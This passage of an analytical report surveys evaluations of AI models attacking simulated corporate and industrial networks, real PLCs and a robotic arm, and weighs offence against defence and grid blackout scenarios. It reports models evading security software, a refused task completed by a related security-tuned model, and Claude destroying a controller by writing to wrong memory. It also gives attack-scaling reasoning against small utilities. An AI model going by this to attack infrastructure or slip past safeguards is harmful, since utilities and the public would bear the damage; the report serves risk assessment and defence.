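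Kimi K3's average is close to Opus 4.6's in the April results. If the two tests are comparable, anyone can now download a model roughly as good at these attacks as the second-best closed model was a few months earlier. AISI found a similar gap for another Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which matched a Claude model released five months before it. The two agencies judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once someone directed it and gave it network access. Many small utilities fit that description, at least in their office networks.

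### Defended networks and human attackers

AI systems perform less impressively in tests that include some defences. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), models attacked networks with security software on individual machines. They sometimes altered their malicious code to get past it, but they overlooked hidden ways in, struggled with long chains of steps after the first break-in, and left signs that could alert defenders. Their results also varied widely between runs. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) notes that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considered attacks by the models then available noisy and fairly easy to detect.

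That noise may not be a lasting weakness. Some of it may come from the test setup, since a model has no reason to avoid alarms if the test doesn't penalize them. In *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026), Paul Shaver of the security firm Armadin says that AI agents can already survey a network without necessarily triggering alerts. A fairer test would end the attempt, or lower the score, when a defender notices the intruder. AISI is building ranges with monitoring and real-time response, which should show how much of the models' present success depends on the absence of defenders.

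*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, reports that in the company's own tests one leading model could carry out every stage of an intrusion on a real network by itself. Models were much worse at finding new vulnerabilities. Nearly all of them found a flaw that the researchers had planted, but all nine frontier models scored zero when the flaw was a genuine one in a large software library, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. One library is a small sample, and AI has found flaws in other real software, but the contrast is still a good reason to distrust scores that come only from planted flaws.

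Customers may also get less help than testers do. The October 2026 update of Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026) reports that every American frontier provider in the test restricted autonomous attacks through refusals, screening or special access. These limits are uneven, since one model refused a task that a related model tuned for security work then carried out.

None of these range scores measures uplift, because the tests had no control group working without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a trial in which half the participants, at several levels of skill, had AI tools and half did not. For three complete attacks, the researchers generally found no statistically significant uplift, though a modest trial can miss a real effect. The models also dated from 2025, before any model had finished AISI's range, so the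 result is weak evidence of how much uplift the models of late 2026 would provide.

### How fast the tasks are getting longer

AISI also tracks progress with smaller, self-contained hacking tasks. It timed human experts on more than a third of them, and experts estimated how long the rest would take. AISI then calculates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

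In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. In a year, the time horizon would nearly triple at the first rate and grow nearly sixfold at the second. The later estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out. AISI also used data from the research non-profit METR to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months for general software work, which is useful support because METR uses different tasks.

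Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the trend, but AISI's tasks are no longer hard enough to measure by how much. Only six take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on the ranges. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. AISI doesn't know whether the two models reflect a faster trend or a single jump.

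A longer time horizon also doesn't necessarily mean that a model can carry out a larger attack. The 20 hours that AISI assigns to its corporate range is far shorter than the six months that Russian hackers spent inside Ukrainian electricity companies in 2015. Attackers spend much of such a campaign waiting, watching and learning how a particular company works, and a model's score on self-contained tasks may not predict how well it would do that.

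### Simulated plants

AISI has one range that includes operational technology, called "Cooling Tower". Mythos Preview failed it in April because it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the attempt didn't test its skill with industrial equipment. In May, the newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so. An AI system can therefore sometimes cross from office computers to simulated industrial ones and complete the attack, if it already has access and nobody is defending. Because the equipment was simulated, the test doesn't show what would have happened to a real cooling system.

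An earlier experiment, in summer 2025, used a more realistic model of a plant. Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, had Claude Sonnet 4 reproduce attacks on a model of a water treatment plant so that defenders could study them. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports the researchers' estimate that the work took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of their ready-made tools failed, Claude switched to another known technique that did the same thing. The time saving is large even for an AI model that is now old, but it is the laboratory's own estimate, and it depended on experts who had already built the tools and knew which attack they wanted.

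### Ninety per cent on paper

The most widely reported industrial result of 2026 covers only the planning of attacks. In October the cybersecurity company Frenos published a study of ten models: six frontier models, two American open-weight models and two foreign ones. Yeni Safak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* divides the study's 16,980 tests into 13,884 individual decisions, 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan, and 576 simulated runs. Three frontier models produced a workable plan in 92.9%, 91.9% and 89.5% of attempts.

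Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* explains that Frenos gave the models information about the target, the access the attacker already had, the actions available and the goal. The models had to put the actions in an order that reached the goal. They did not have to gather the information themselves, which takes up much of a real intruder's time.

Frenos's own researchers scored the plans by checking whether each would reach its goal in a simulation. If each simulated run tested one plan, the runs covered fewer than a quarter of the plans, and the researchers must have scored the rest some other way. Frenos also sells security services to the kind of company it was warning. That isn't a reason to dismiss the study, but outsiders can't repeat it because Frenos didn't name the models.

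Frenos acknowledged that even the successful models sometimes left out necessary steps or assumed access they didn't have. An experienced engineer could fix such gaps in a plan, but an AI system carrying out a real attack alone might get stuck or alert the operators. The study shows that some models can reason about industrial attacks when someone supplies the facts, but not that they can find a real plant, get in and carry out the plan.

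The other models did far worse. The best foreign open-weight model succeeded in 36.2% of attempts, three frontier models in 17.9% to 31.9%, and the best American open-weight model in 5.2%. Some of the low scores may reflect refusals rather than lack of ability, but it is hard to tell without the models' names. Harry Thomas, a co-founder of Frenos, told Sabin that the researchers had used a fairly simple setup and that better tools could have raised the scores.

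### From a plan to a real controller

Researchers at another security company, Forescout, tried the next stage on real hardware. They already had an exploit for one model of PLC and wanted Claude to adapt it to a similar model from the same manufacturer. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that water utilities, among others, use controllers like these.

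Claude succeeded, but only with a lot of expert help. The researchers gave it the older exploit, the controller's software and a physical device to practise on. They had to steer it away from dead ends and switch to a stronger version of the model partway through. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in fees. Once the exploit worked, Claude wrote two harmless demonstrations of control over the device in only 12 minutes. When the researchers asked it to go further, it wrote to the wrong part of the controller's memory and destroyed the device.

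An OC1 amateur could afford the fee on a $1,000 budget, but wouldn't have had the researcher. Forescout concedes that the researcher might have done the job faster, more cheaply and without losing the controller by working alone, so the uplift for an expert may have been negative. The accident is also hard to count as a success for an attacker. A dead controller could stop a pump, but an intruder who destroys one by mistake has lost control of the result and probably alerted the operators.

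This test understates what was possible by September, because its strongest model was Opus 4.6, which Mythos Preview had clearly beaten on AISI's range in April. It also measured an unusually hard way to break in. The attackers who disrupted American water controllers in 2026 connected with the manufacturer's own software, so most attackers don't need the skill that Forescout tested. Better AI would matter more for controllers that have passwords and other basic protections but still contain old flaws.

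### Moving a robotic arm

In October Booz Allen published the most complete industrial test so far. Its laboratory imitates a factory, with hundreds of devices, real controllers, a motor drive and a robotic arm. The researchers told the AI models which parts of the network they could attack but gave them no manuals or engineering documents. The models reached all eight goals, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). In one run a model went from breaking through the outer defences to acting inside the control network in just over 16 minutes. In the last test a model found the robotic arm, took control of it and moved it.

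As a safety rule, the models had to pause for human approval before any physical action. A real attacker would give that approval, so the pauses don't show a limit on what the models could do. The models recovered from mistakes. One altered the wrong copy of the operators' display, saw that nothing had changed, then found the right copy and took over the screens. The same model found a computer with open connections to 14 industrial devices. From there it could have sent commands to the devices while showing the operators false readings, as Stuxnet did.

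Firewalls and other defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, and one controller initially rejected a stop command. The models often found another route, but mostly by using default passwords and the equipment's normal commands, so the test is more informative about poorly protected plants than well-protected ones. In the failed intrusion at the Mexican water utility, the attacker's AI likewise saved time without inventing a new exploit. Booz Allen, which sells cyber services to governments, chose the goals, built the plant and judged the results. Help Net Security doesn't report how many attempts each success took, so "eight out of eight" can't be treated as a success rate.

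Even so, this is much stronger evidence than a plan, because real equipment moved. Wrecking a plant would be harder. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) draws on Kaspersky's research to argue that attackers who reach machinery differ mainly in whether they understand it well enough to break it. Sending a command to a controller is fairly easy, but causing a lasting failure may require knowing which pressure would burst a pipe or how long a motor can run dry. Booz Allen's models needed little of that knowledge to find an arm and move it.

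To cause a regional blackout, an attacker would have to do this at many substations with different equipment, at nearly the same moment, and then keep engineers from restoring power. Booz Allen's test covered one model factory, and AISI's two ranges are small networks with nobody defending them.

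## Does AI help attackers more than defenders?

A model that can find a software flaw for an intruder can also find it for the people who maintain the software. Which side gains more depends largely on how fast the owner of a system installs fixes. AI may already be making web browsers safer, because their makers can send fixes to users automatically. A waterworks that can't take its controllers offline to update them benefits much less from finding a flaw, because attackers can still exploit it.

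### One flaw against many

An attacker may need only one serious flaw, whereas defenders who want to guarantee security have to find and repair them all. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a scientific review, gives this as the main reason to expect attackers to benefit. Attackers can also tolerate more failures from AI than defenders can. An attacker can rerun a model that succeeds once in twenty tries, but no utility would install a defensive program that shut off the pumps once in twenty. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) lists this difference among the usual arguments for an attacker's advantage, along with the cost and slowness of repairs. Defenders in critical sectors also need assurance about the quality of AI tools, which attackers do not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these defenders lack a standard way to check that quality, which makes them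 slower to adopt the tools.

Attackers can also work on many targets at once. Someone who knows of a flaw in one product can scan thousands of systems for it, while each owner repairs one device at a time. Largely for this reason, the Center for AI Safety concludes that AI currently favours attackers.

Defenders also have advantages. A software company has the source code and can test a program before releasing it. Its customers have records of normal activity on their networks, which AI can search for signs of an intruder. A single update from the company removes a flaw from every copy that installs it. In the Center for AI Safety's *Cybersecurity and AI*, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman argues that an ideal defender would leave no flaws, so even an ideal attacker couldn't get in. He still expects dramatic AI-enabled incidents because so many system owners run outdated or badly configured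 software.

One flaw is also rarely enough for a large attack. An intruder usually has to take many steps, and defenders may notice any of them. Taking over AISI's simulated company network, for example, requires 32 steps. Defenders lose this protection when a controller is on the open internet with its factory password, because an intruder then needs only one step.

### When more effort helps the defender

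Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, asked what happens when both sides invest more. They modelled the search for zero days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's developers and users don't yet know about. A system contains N vulnerabilities. The attacker's effort is enough to find A of them and the defender's is enough to find D, and each side finds a random selection. The attacker gets a zero day from each flaw that the defender misses, so the expected number is

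A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D is larger than N.

When attackers and defenders put equal and increasing effort into finding vulnerabilities, the attacker can benefit at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a system with ten vulnerabilities, if each side can find one, the attacker can expect 0.9 zero days, meaning flaws the defender hasn't found. That number peaks at 2.5 when each side can find five, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten. At low effort, the two sides rarely find the same flaw, so extra searching mostly gives the attacker more to use. At high effort, the defender has found nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of land invasions, where the defender eventually has enough troops to hold the whole border.

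Better AI would act like extra effort on both sides, helping attackers at first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe nonetheless called the short-term effect of automation ambiguous, because automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defenders. The long-term advantage for defenders also depends on the flaws running out. AI coding assistants can introduce new ones, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* warns, so defenders would have to find flaws faster than programmers and their tools create them.

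For infrastructure, the model's least realistic assumption is that defenders fix every flaw they find. If they repair half or less of what they find, then under this formula extra effort on both sides never reduces the number of flaws the attacker can use. For example, with ten flaws, equal effort and half of the defenders' finds repaired, that number rises until both sides have found everything, and five flaws remain open.

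### The exposure window

The difference between a browser and a controller is easier to see when measured in days. Suppose a flaw becomes public today and the manufacturer releases a fix immediately. The exposure window is the time the owner takes to install the fix minus the time an attacker takes to write a working exploit, or zero if the owner is faster. The figures in this table are invented.

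| System | Owner installs the fix after | Window if an exploit takes 30 days | Window if an exploit takes 1 day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office software | 14 days | None | 13 days |
| Industrial controller | 365 days | 335 days | 364 days |

With faster exploit writing, the office software goes from safe to exposed for almost two weeks. The controller was already exposed for most of the year, and its period of exposure grows by only 9%.

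For slow-patched equipment, the number of attackers therefore matters more than their speed. If AI also raised the number of capable attackers from one to three, the controller's exposure would go from 335 attacker-days to 1,092. Only 87 of the 757 extra attacker-days would come from faster exploit writing. Thapa and colleagues likewise count a larger pool of attackers among the main effects of AI on infrastructure. The owner could still cut the controller's window roughly in half by installing the fix after 180 days.

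Many attacks on infrastructure don't need an exploit. The controller at Aliquippa was vulnerable from the day the utility installed it with the factory password, and would have remained so until someone changed that password. Such a device is in more danger when more people search for it, but not when attackers can write exploits faster.

New flaws keep appearing, so defenders have a queue to work through. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes an example in which AI quadruples both the arrival of new vulnerabilities and the rate of attacks. Successful exploits rise disproportionately if defenders don't use AI too. In another example from the paper, AI speeds up both sides and makes patching faster, but defenders still discover flaws too slowly, and the number of exploits grows without limit. Both examples use illustrative numbers, so they don't show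 which side is ahead today, but they suggest that speeding up one stage of defence may achieve little if another stage stays slow.

### Why small water systems become worth attacking

The Foundation for American Innovation's *America’s Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* (2026) gives a good account of where extra attacks might go. The United States has about 170,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems and no national or regional control room. More than 97% of public water systems serve fewer than 10,000 customers, according to the Cyber Readiness Institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. This fragmentation used to protect them, since breaking into each one by hand was seldom worth the effort.

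Automation changes that calculation. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a hacker needs 40 hours to attack one utility. Attacking 500 of them would take about ten years of full-time work. If AI cut the hacker's work to one hour per attack, the same hacker could finish in three months.

The equipment varies much less than its owners do. The foundation counted 713 US government advisories from 2010 to July 2026 about flaws in industrial control products used in the water sector. More than half concerned products from Siemens, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric or ABB. Advisories are an imperfect guide to market share, since researchers may examine well-known brands more closely, but this concentration suggests that an attacker could often use the same method at many plants.

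Shared equipment should also help defenders, because one manufacturer can write a fix for thousands of plants, but the foundation explains that this works less well than it does for phones. Contractors set up each plant differently, so an operator should test an update against its own combination of equipment and then find a safe time to install it. Some water operators decline even vital security updates because they can't stay offline for long and a failed update could interrupt service. Small utilities generally employ no security specialists to manage this process.

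None of this makes any single attack more severe. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace said in Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) that AI gives attackers more speed and reach, but that the equipment was already exposed and difficult to patch. Five hundred small outages in different towns could still be harder to repair if they happened in the same week than if they were spread over a year, because many small utilities rely on outside contractors and would all need them at once.

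### What AI has repaired in competitions

The best controlled evidence on automated repair comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition that the US military's research agency, DARPA, concluded in August 2025. Organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, and seven teams entered AI systems that worked without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws, or 86%, and patched 43, or 68%. A year earlier, in the semifinal, they had found 37% and patched 25%. The finalists took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and a successful task cost about $152. (Older accounts give 77% and 61%, because DARPA originally counted 70 planted flaws.)

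The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. They produced patches for 11, all in Java programs. According to the news site CyberScoop, they patched none of the six flaws in C programs. Six is a small sample, and the models are now old. But manufacturers write much of the software inside industrial devices in C, so this result is more relevant to a power station than the overall success rate is.

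In *Cybersecurity AI*, other researchers set AI agents against each other in contests where each side attacked its opponent while trying to keep its own services running. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reports that across 23 of these contests, defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep services available or stop every intrusion.

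*Certifying Ghosts* interprets this as an equilibrium between attack and defence, which is too strong a conclusion. A test with 23 contests could easily miss a real difference, and patching a flaw isn't directly comparable to breaking in through one. The agents could also change their own machines at any time, which the operators of a waterworks can't do. *Cybersecurity AI* claims only that an advantage for attackers is "not an inevitability", which is easier to accept.

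### Thousands of flaws, hundreds of repairs

Project Glasswing has tried AI-driven defence on a much larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected companies and open-source developers access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. About a month later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

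Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Business customers patched their own code much faster because they didn't have to wait for anyone else to accept the report and write the fix. They used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

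The November figures look worse at first sight. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public record of open-source flaws had reached 37,966 findings, with only 217 marked as fixed. Since September, the record had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) repeats the figure of 217, which makes the programme look like a failure.

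Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's own dashboard and found the analysis partly unfair. Anthropic counts 629 flaws for which maintainers had published fixes, whether or not they replied to its report. It had reported only 5,087 of the findings to maintainers, so they could not have fixed most of the rest in response to a report. On these figures, about 12% of the reported flaws have a fix, compared with 0.6% when 217 is divided by all the findings. The 12% is still low, though some of the reports are recent and some may not describe real flaws.

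Nobody knows how many of the findings are real. Anthropic reports that 94.2% were valid, but that figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms have checked, and it includes duplicates as valid. By contrast, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine. Checking such reports takes time that maintainers could spend on repairs.

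VulnCheck also tracked 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. It sees this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but a successful defensive programme would also lead to few attacks, because maintainers usually try to fix a flaw before they publish it. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so both have an interest in how people interpret these numbers. Outsiders can't see the repairs Anthropic's partners made in their own products, and those repairs may be the larger part of the benefit.

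The number of findings marked as duplicates rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. If other people had independently found most of these flaws, that would be some evidence of the overlap that Garfinkel and Dafoe thought would help defenders. The increase could also come from a change in how Anthropic keeps its records.

More engineers can speed up the repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat have put $5 billion and 20,000 engineers into a project called Lightwell. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, the project has fixed over 400 previously unknown flaws in Java software since June. The engineers also adapt fixes to older versions that customers still run. Owners of old industrial equipment need this kind of help, but the early adopters are large banks and card companies, which can afford the service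 and have staff to install the fixes.

### Software with fewer flaws to find

Defenders could also try to remove whole classes of flaws at once. In older languages such as C and C++, a programming mistake can let an intruder read or overwrite memory that should be out of reach. Memory-safe languages prevent most of these mistakes, and AI could help translate old programs into them. Formal verification goes further by proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, both methods would reduce N, the number of flaws available to either side.

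Newman recommends both, but as possibilities rather than proven results. Writing around 2024, he considered formal verification impractical for complex systems and thought AI might change this. AI has become far better at programming since then, so his caution may be out of date. Even if proofs became easy to produce, the limits he describes would remain: a specification can be wrong, and an intruder can trick an employee who has legitimate access. A proof also wouldn't change a factory-set password, and a plant wouldn't benefit until it installed the new software.

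### A head start for defenders

Because fixing bugs takes longer than finding them, defenders would benefit from getting the best models first. Newman proposes that developers delay releasing a model that is good at finding bugs until defenders have used it privately on common software and users have installed the resulting patches. Glasswing puts part of this idea into practice. Anthropic argued in May that other companies would soon build models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model safely.

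The head start was short. By July, four publicly available closed models had completed the simulated network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to complete, in April. Their developers could at least refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts.

The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejects the claim that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. AISI measured a clear lead for Mythos in April, but on attacks through a network, which is a different skill. If other models were already about as good at finding vulnerabilities, restricting Mythos would have held attackers back less than Anthropic hoped.

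Open-weight models set a firmer limit on any head start, because a developer can't withdraw or monitor a model that people run on their own computers. Nobody has precisely measured how far they lag in cyber ability, but five months is a reasonable guess for models below the very top, based on test results for DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Kimi K3. The lag could be longer for the hardest attacks, and the theft of a leading model's weights could end the head start at any time.

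Suppose open-weight models take 150 days to catch up, and defenders find a flaw on the first day. Under the software industry's usual convention, which Anthropic follows, the finder publishes the details after 90 days unless a patch comes sooner. If the fix comes out on day 90, owners have 60 days to install it before open-weight models catch up. Office software that takes 14 days to patch is protected well before then. A controller that takes a year to patch stays vulnerable for 305 days after day 150. Its owner may even be worse off than if nobody had found the flaw, because a published fix can show attackers where to look.

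When open-weight models catch up, defenders keep every repair they have already installed. They also gain a tool that volunteers and small companies can use without asking anyone for access. A utility could run such a model on its own machines without sending details of its network to an outside company. *Certifying Ghosts* cites a test in which a small self-hosted model defended about as well as a leading one and, in one complex scenario, detected the attacker ten times faster. A utility would still need someone to run the model and act on its warnings.

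Attackers are already using open-weight models that trail the best ones. The Chinese groups that more than doubled their attacks mostly used DeepSeek. Restricting the best models does less to stop attackers who are content with weaker ones, which are often good enough against small utilities. Early access to the best models will protect infrastructure better if the manufacturers of industrial controllers and the contractors who install them also get it, with enough time to install fixes in the plants.

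## How large a blackout could an attack cause?

A failure in one part of a power grid can spread to the rest, so an attack could cause a blackout that extends far beyond the machines the attacker controls. Making the blackout last is much harder. GovAI concludes that a blackout costing $100 billion would require coordinated attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets.

### Keeping supply equal to demand

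Power stations generate electricity, high-voltage lines carry it over long distances, and local lines deliver it to homes and businesses. Substations connect these parts, and the transformers inside them raise or lower the voltage. The United States has about 3,300 utilities and 55,000 substations, according to *A Cyberattack on the U.S. Power Grid*, a memo by Robert Knake for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

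Power lines can't store electricity, so generation has to match consumption from second to second. Operators judge how close the match is by the frequency of the alternating current, normally 60 cycles a second in North America. When people use more power than the stations produce, the difference comes out of the energy of the spinning turbines, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When people use less, the turbines speed up and the frequency rises.

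Operators forecast demand hours or days ahead so they can schedule reserves, as CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains. Some reserves are generators already running below full power, and others can start within an hour. Because of these reserves, losing one power station usually doesn't affect customers, as when hackers reportedly shut down a British one in July 2026. In the north-eastern United States, an attacker would have to remove more than 18,000 megawatts of generation before an outage began, according to Lloyd's *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015). That is about 9% of the region's peak demand.

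### How a failure spreads

A much smaller loss can start a blackout if it takes out a line that other lines depend on. Suppose three lines each carry 60 units of power and can safely carry 80. If one fails, the other two must carry 90 each. Automatic switches called protective relays then disconnect them before they overheat. The area they supplied has to draw its power through other lines, which may overload too.

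As lines drop out, the grid can split into islands. If an island has too few power stations, its frequency falls, and operators or automatic equipment must quickly cut off some customers to bring demand back in line with supply. If they cut off too few, generators disconnect to avoid damage, the shortage gets worse, and the whole island can go dark within minutes.

Other systems can speed up a cascade. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how a failure in Italy's electricity grid in 2003 spread to the communication network, and the cascade grew because each network depended on the other. A blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada the same year cut power to 50 million people. No attacker was involved in either case. Knake also cites a scenario in which the loss of nine transformers causes widespread outages.

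A huge blackout therefore does not require a huge attack. But the relays that spread a cascade also protect the equipment, so most of a blacked-out grid is undamaged and engineers can restart it.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most power stations need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and control systems run on it. After a complete blackout, operators begin with the few that can start alone, such as some hydroelectric plants and gas turbines. They use these to send power to other stations and reconnect customers in small groups, so that demand never exceeds supply. Before joining two restored sections of the grid, they have to match the voltage, frequency and timing of the current on both sides, because a mismatch can wreck a generator.

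The 2024 LessWrong post *Electric Grid Cyberattack* estimates that undamaged coal, oil and gas plants with steam turbines would be running again within 18 to 24 hours. Most other gas plants, and wind and solar farms, would restart much sooner. After the 2003 blackout, some American customers waited about four days for power, though many had it back earlier.

After a cyberattack, operators also have to decide whether they can trust their computers. Knake notes that Ukrainian utilities limited the 2015 blackout by switching to manual control. Most experts he cites think this would be difficult in the United States, where some newer systems might not have manual controls.

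Broken equipment takes far longer to replace. Large transformers are expensive, and manufacturers build each one for a particular site, which takes months. Idaho National Laboratory's *Securing the Modern Grid* (2026) warns that the United States has no capacity to manufacture transformers for the highest voltages. Congress told the Department of Energy to study a stockpile, but in 2023 government auditors found that the department had set neither practical objectives nor deadlines for the work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Attacks on Ukraine’s Electric Grid*.

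Even if a damaged transformer takes months to replace, the blackout may be shorter, because operators can often send power by another route or ration what remains by cutting off districts in turn. To cause a long blackout, an attacker has to damage so much equipment that no other route is left, or prevent engineers from returning working equipment to service.

### A hundred million people for a week

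GovAI examined both approaches. It started from a loss of $100 billion, worked back to the blackout that would cause that loss, and then to the attack that would cause the blackout. The blackout came to about 700 million person-days, which GovAI describes as roughly 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

This comparison is roughly right, but the ratio depends on how many people each Ukrainian customer represents. If each customer cut off in the December 2015 attack, the largest recorded case, was a household of three, the ratio is about 4,000. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* supports counting households, since it reports that about 225,000 households were affected. If each customer was one person, the attack caused at most 57,500 person-days without power, and the ratio is about 12,000.

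The 2016 attack was probably smaller by this measure, although it may have reached more people. It left a fifth of Kyiv's citizens without power, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Ukraine blackouts caused by malware attacks warn against evolving cybersecurity threats* (2024). Kyiv has about 3 million people, so an hour's outage for a fifth of them comes to about 25,000 person-days. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* gives the number affected in 2016 as 225,000, but this figure seems to belong to the 2015 attack.

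GovAI considers two pathways to the $100 billion blackout. Attackers could physically damage critical grid equipment, or they could trigger a cascading blackout and then sustain it. GovAI found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either pathway, so no test of just one skill could show that an AI system would be unable to help.

According to GovAI, the limit on attackers is their operational capacity, meaning their ability to combine many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. A team might include people who can break into office networks, engineers who understand substations, and planners who know which failures would spread. The team would have to keep its access at every site until the day of the attack, while utilities replaced equipment and changed passwords for unrelated reasons.

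The war in Ukraine gives some idea of the effort needed to keep a grid down. Russia attacked Ukrainian energy infrastructure 1,225 times in 2025, more than in the previous three years combined, according to a count relayed by Power Magazine. One strike in November involved 450 drones. The attacks did enormous damage, but even with missiles and drones, Russia had to keep attacking because engineers kept making repairs. Hackers would also risk losing their access once defenders learned how they got in.

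AI may weaken this constraint more than it would weaken a purely technical one, because copies of a model can work on many networks at once and a small group can direct them without recruiting a hundred specialists. The GTG-1002 hackers used Claude against about 30 organisations, though only to spy. The attack on French refrigerators reached about 700 sites in one night, but it used a very simple method. Nobody has yet combined that breadth with the depth of the Ukrainian operations, and a $100 billion attack would need both.

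### What reliability does to a large attack

Large operations are difficult partly because small chances of failure compound. Suppose an attack has 50 independent steps that must all succeed. If each step works 90% of the time, the whole attack has a 0.5% chance of success (0.9^50). At 99% reliability per step, the chance is 60%. An improvement that looks minor in a test of one step would make the whole attack more than a hundred times as likely to succeed.

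Real attacks may not follow this rule, which would change the result greatly. All the examples in this table use the same 90% reliability.

| What the attackers need | Chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| All 50 steps, with one try at each | 0.5% |
| All 50 steps, with a second try after any failure | 60% |
| The same, but one first failure in five exposes the operation | 24% |
| Any 50 successes out of 60 targets | 97% |
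| One method that works at all 50 sites or at none | 90% |

A second try helps so much because it raises each step's reliability from 90% to 99%, but only if the two tries are independent. If the first failed because the attacker misunderstood the equipment, the second will probably fail too.

Spare targets help even more, because the attackers no longer need to succeed at every site. But they create more chances to get caught. If each of the 60 sites carried a 2% risk of a discovery that ended the whole operation, the attackers would have a 30% chance of reaching the chosen day undetected. Some targets also matter more than others, so hitting 50 easy ones may not cause the blackout that hitting 50 carefully chosen ones would.

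When sites share equipment, attacks on them succeed or fail together. *Electric Grid Cyberattack* points out that compromising 50 generators needn't take 50 times the effort of compromising one, since the same exploit may work on many of them. For the same reason, a single update could stop the attack everywhere if every owner installed it.

This also makes it less certain that solar panels and batteries will make grids safer. *Surfing the Wave* (2025), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, argues that they spread generation over many more sites, so an attacker has to disrupt more targets. This works well if the sites are really separate. But Idaho National Laboratory reports that Chinese manufacturers produce 70% to 90% of essential grid components, including batteries, control systems and inverters (which convert current from solar panels and batteries for the grid). If a thousand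 solar farms all depend on the same company's remote-control service, an attacker may be able to disrupt them all by compromising that service.

There is no good estimate of how likely such an attack is. The security firm Centrii puts the chance of a major cyberattack on grid batteries within five years at 92%, as reported in Batteries International's *Latest analysis warns on BESS cyber security as ‘billion-dollar-blackouts’ loom* (2026). Such a precise number deserves little trust when there is no record of past attacks to base it on, especially when it comes from a firm that sells security.

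### Fifty generators or four hundred?

The best-known scenario of an attack on the American grid requires far fewer successes than GovAI's upper range. *Business Blackout* (2015), a Lloyd's report by University of Cambridge researchers, describes a hypothetical attack in which malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern United States on a summer day, setting off a cascade that blacks out 15 states and Washington, D.C.

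The attackers in this scenario expect some attempts to fail. They break into more than 100 sites, but protective equipment makes the attack unworkable at 57% of the control rooms. Half the affected area has power again within three days. Operators restore power to 90% of the area within two weeks in the mildest version and in four weeks in the most extreme version, in which the attackers damage 100 generators.

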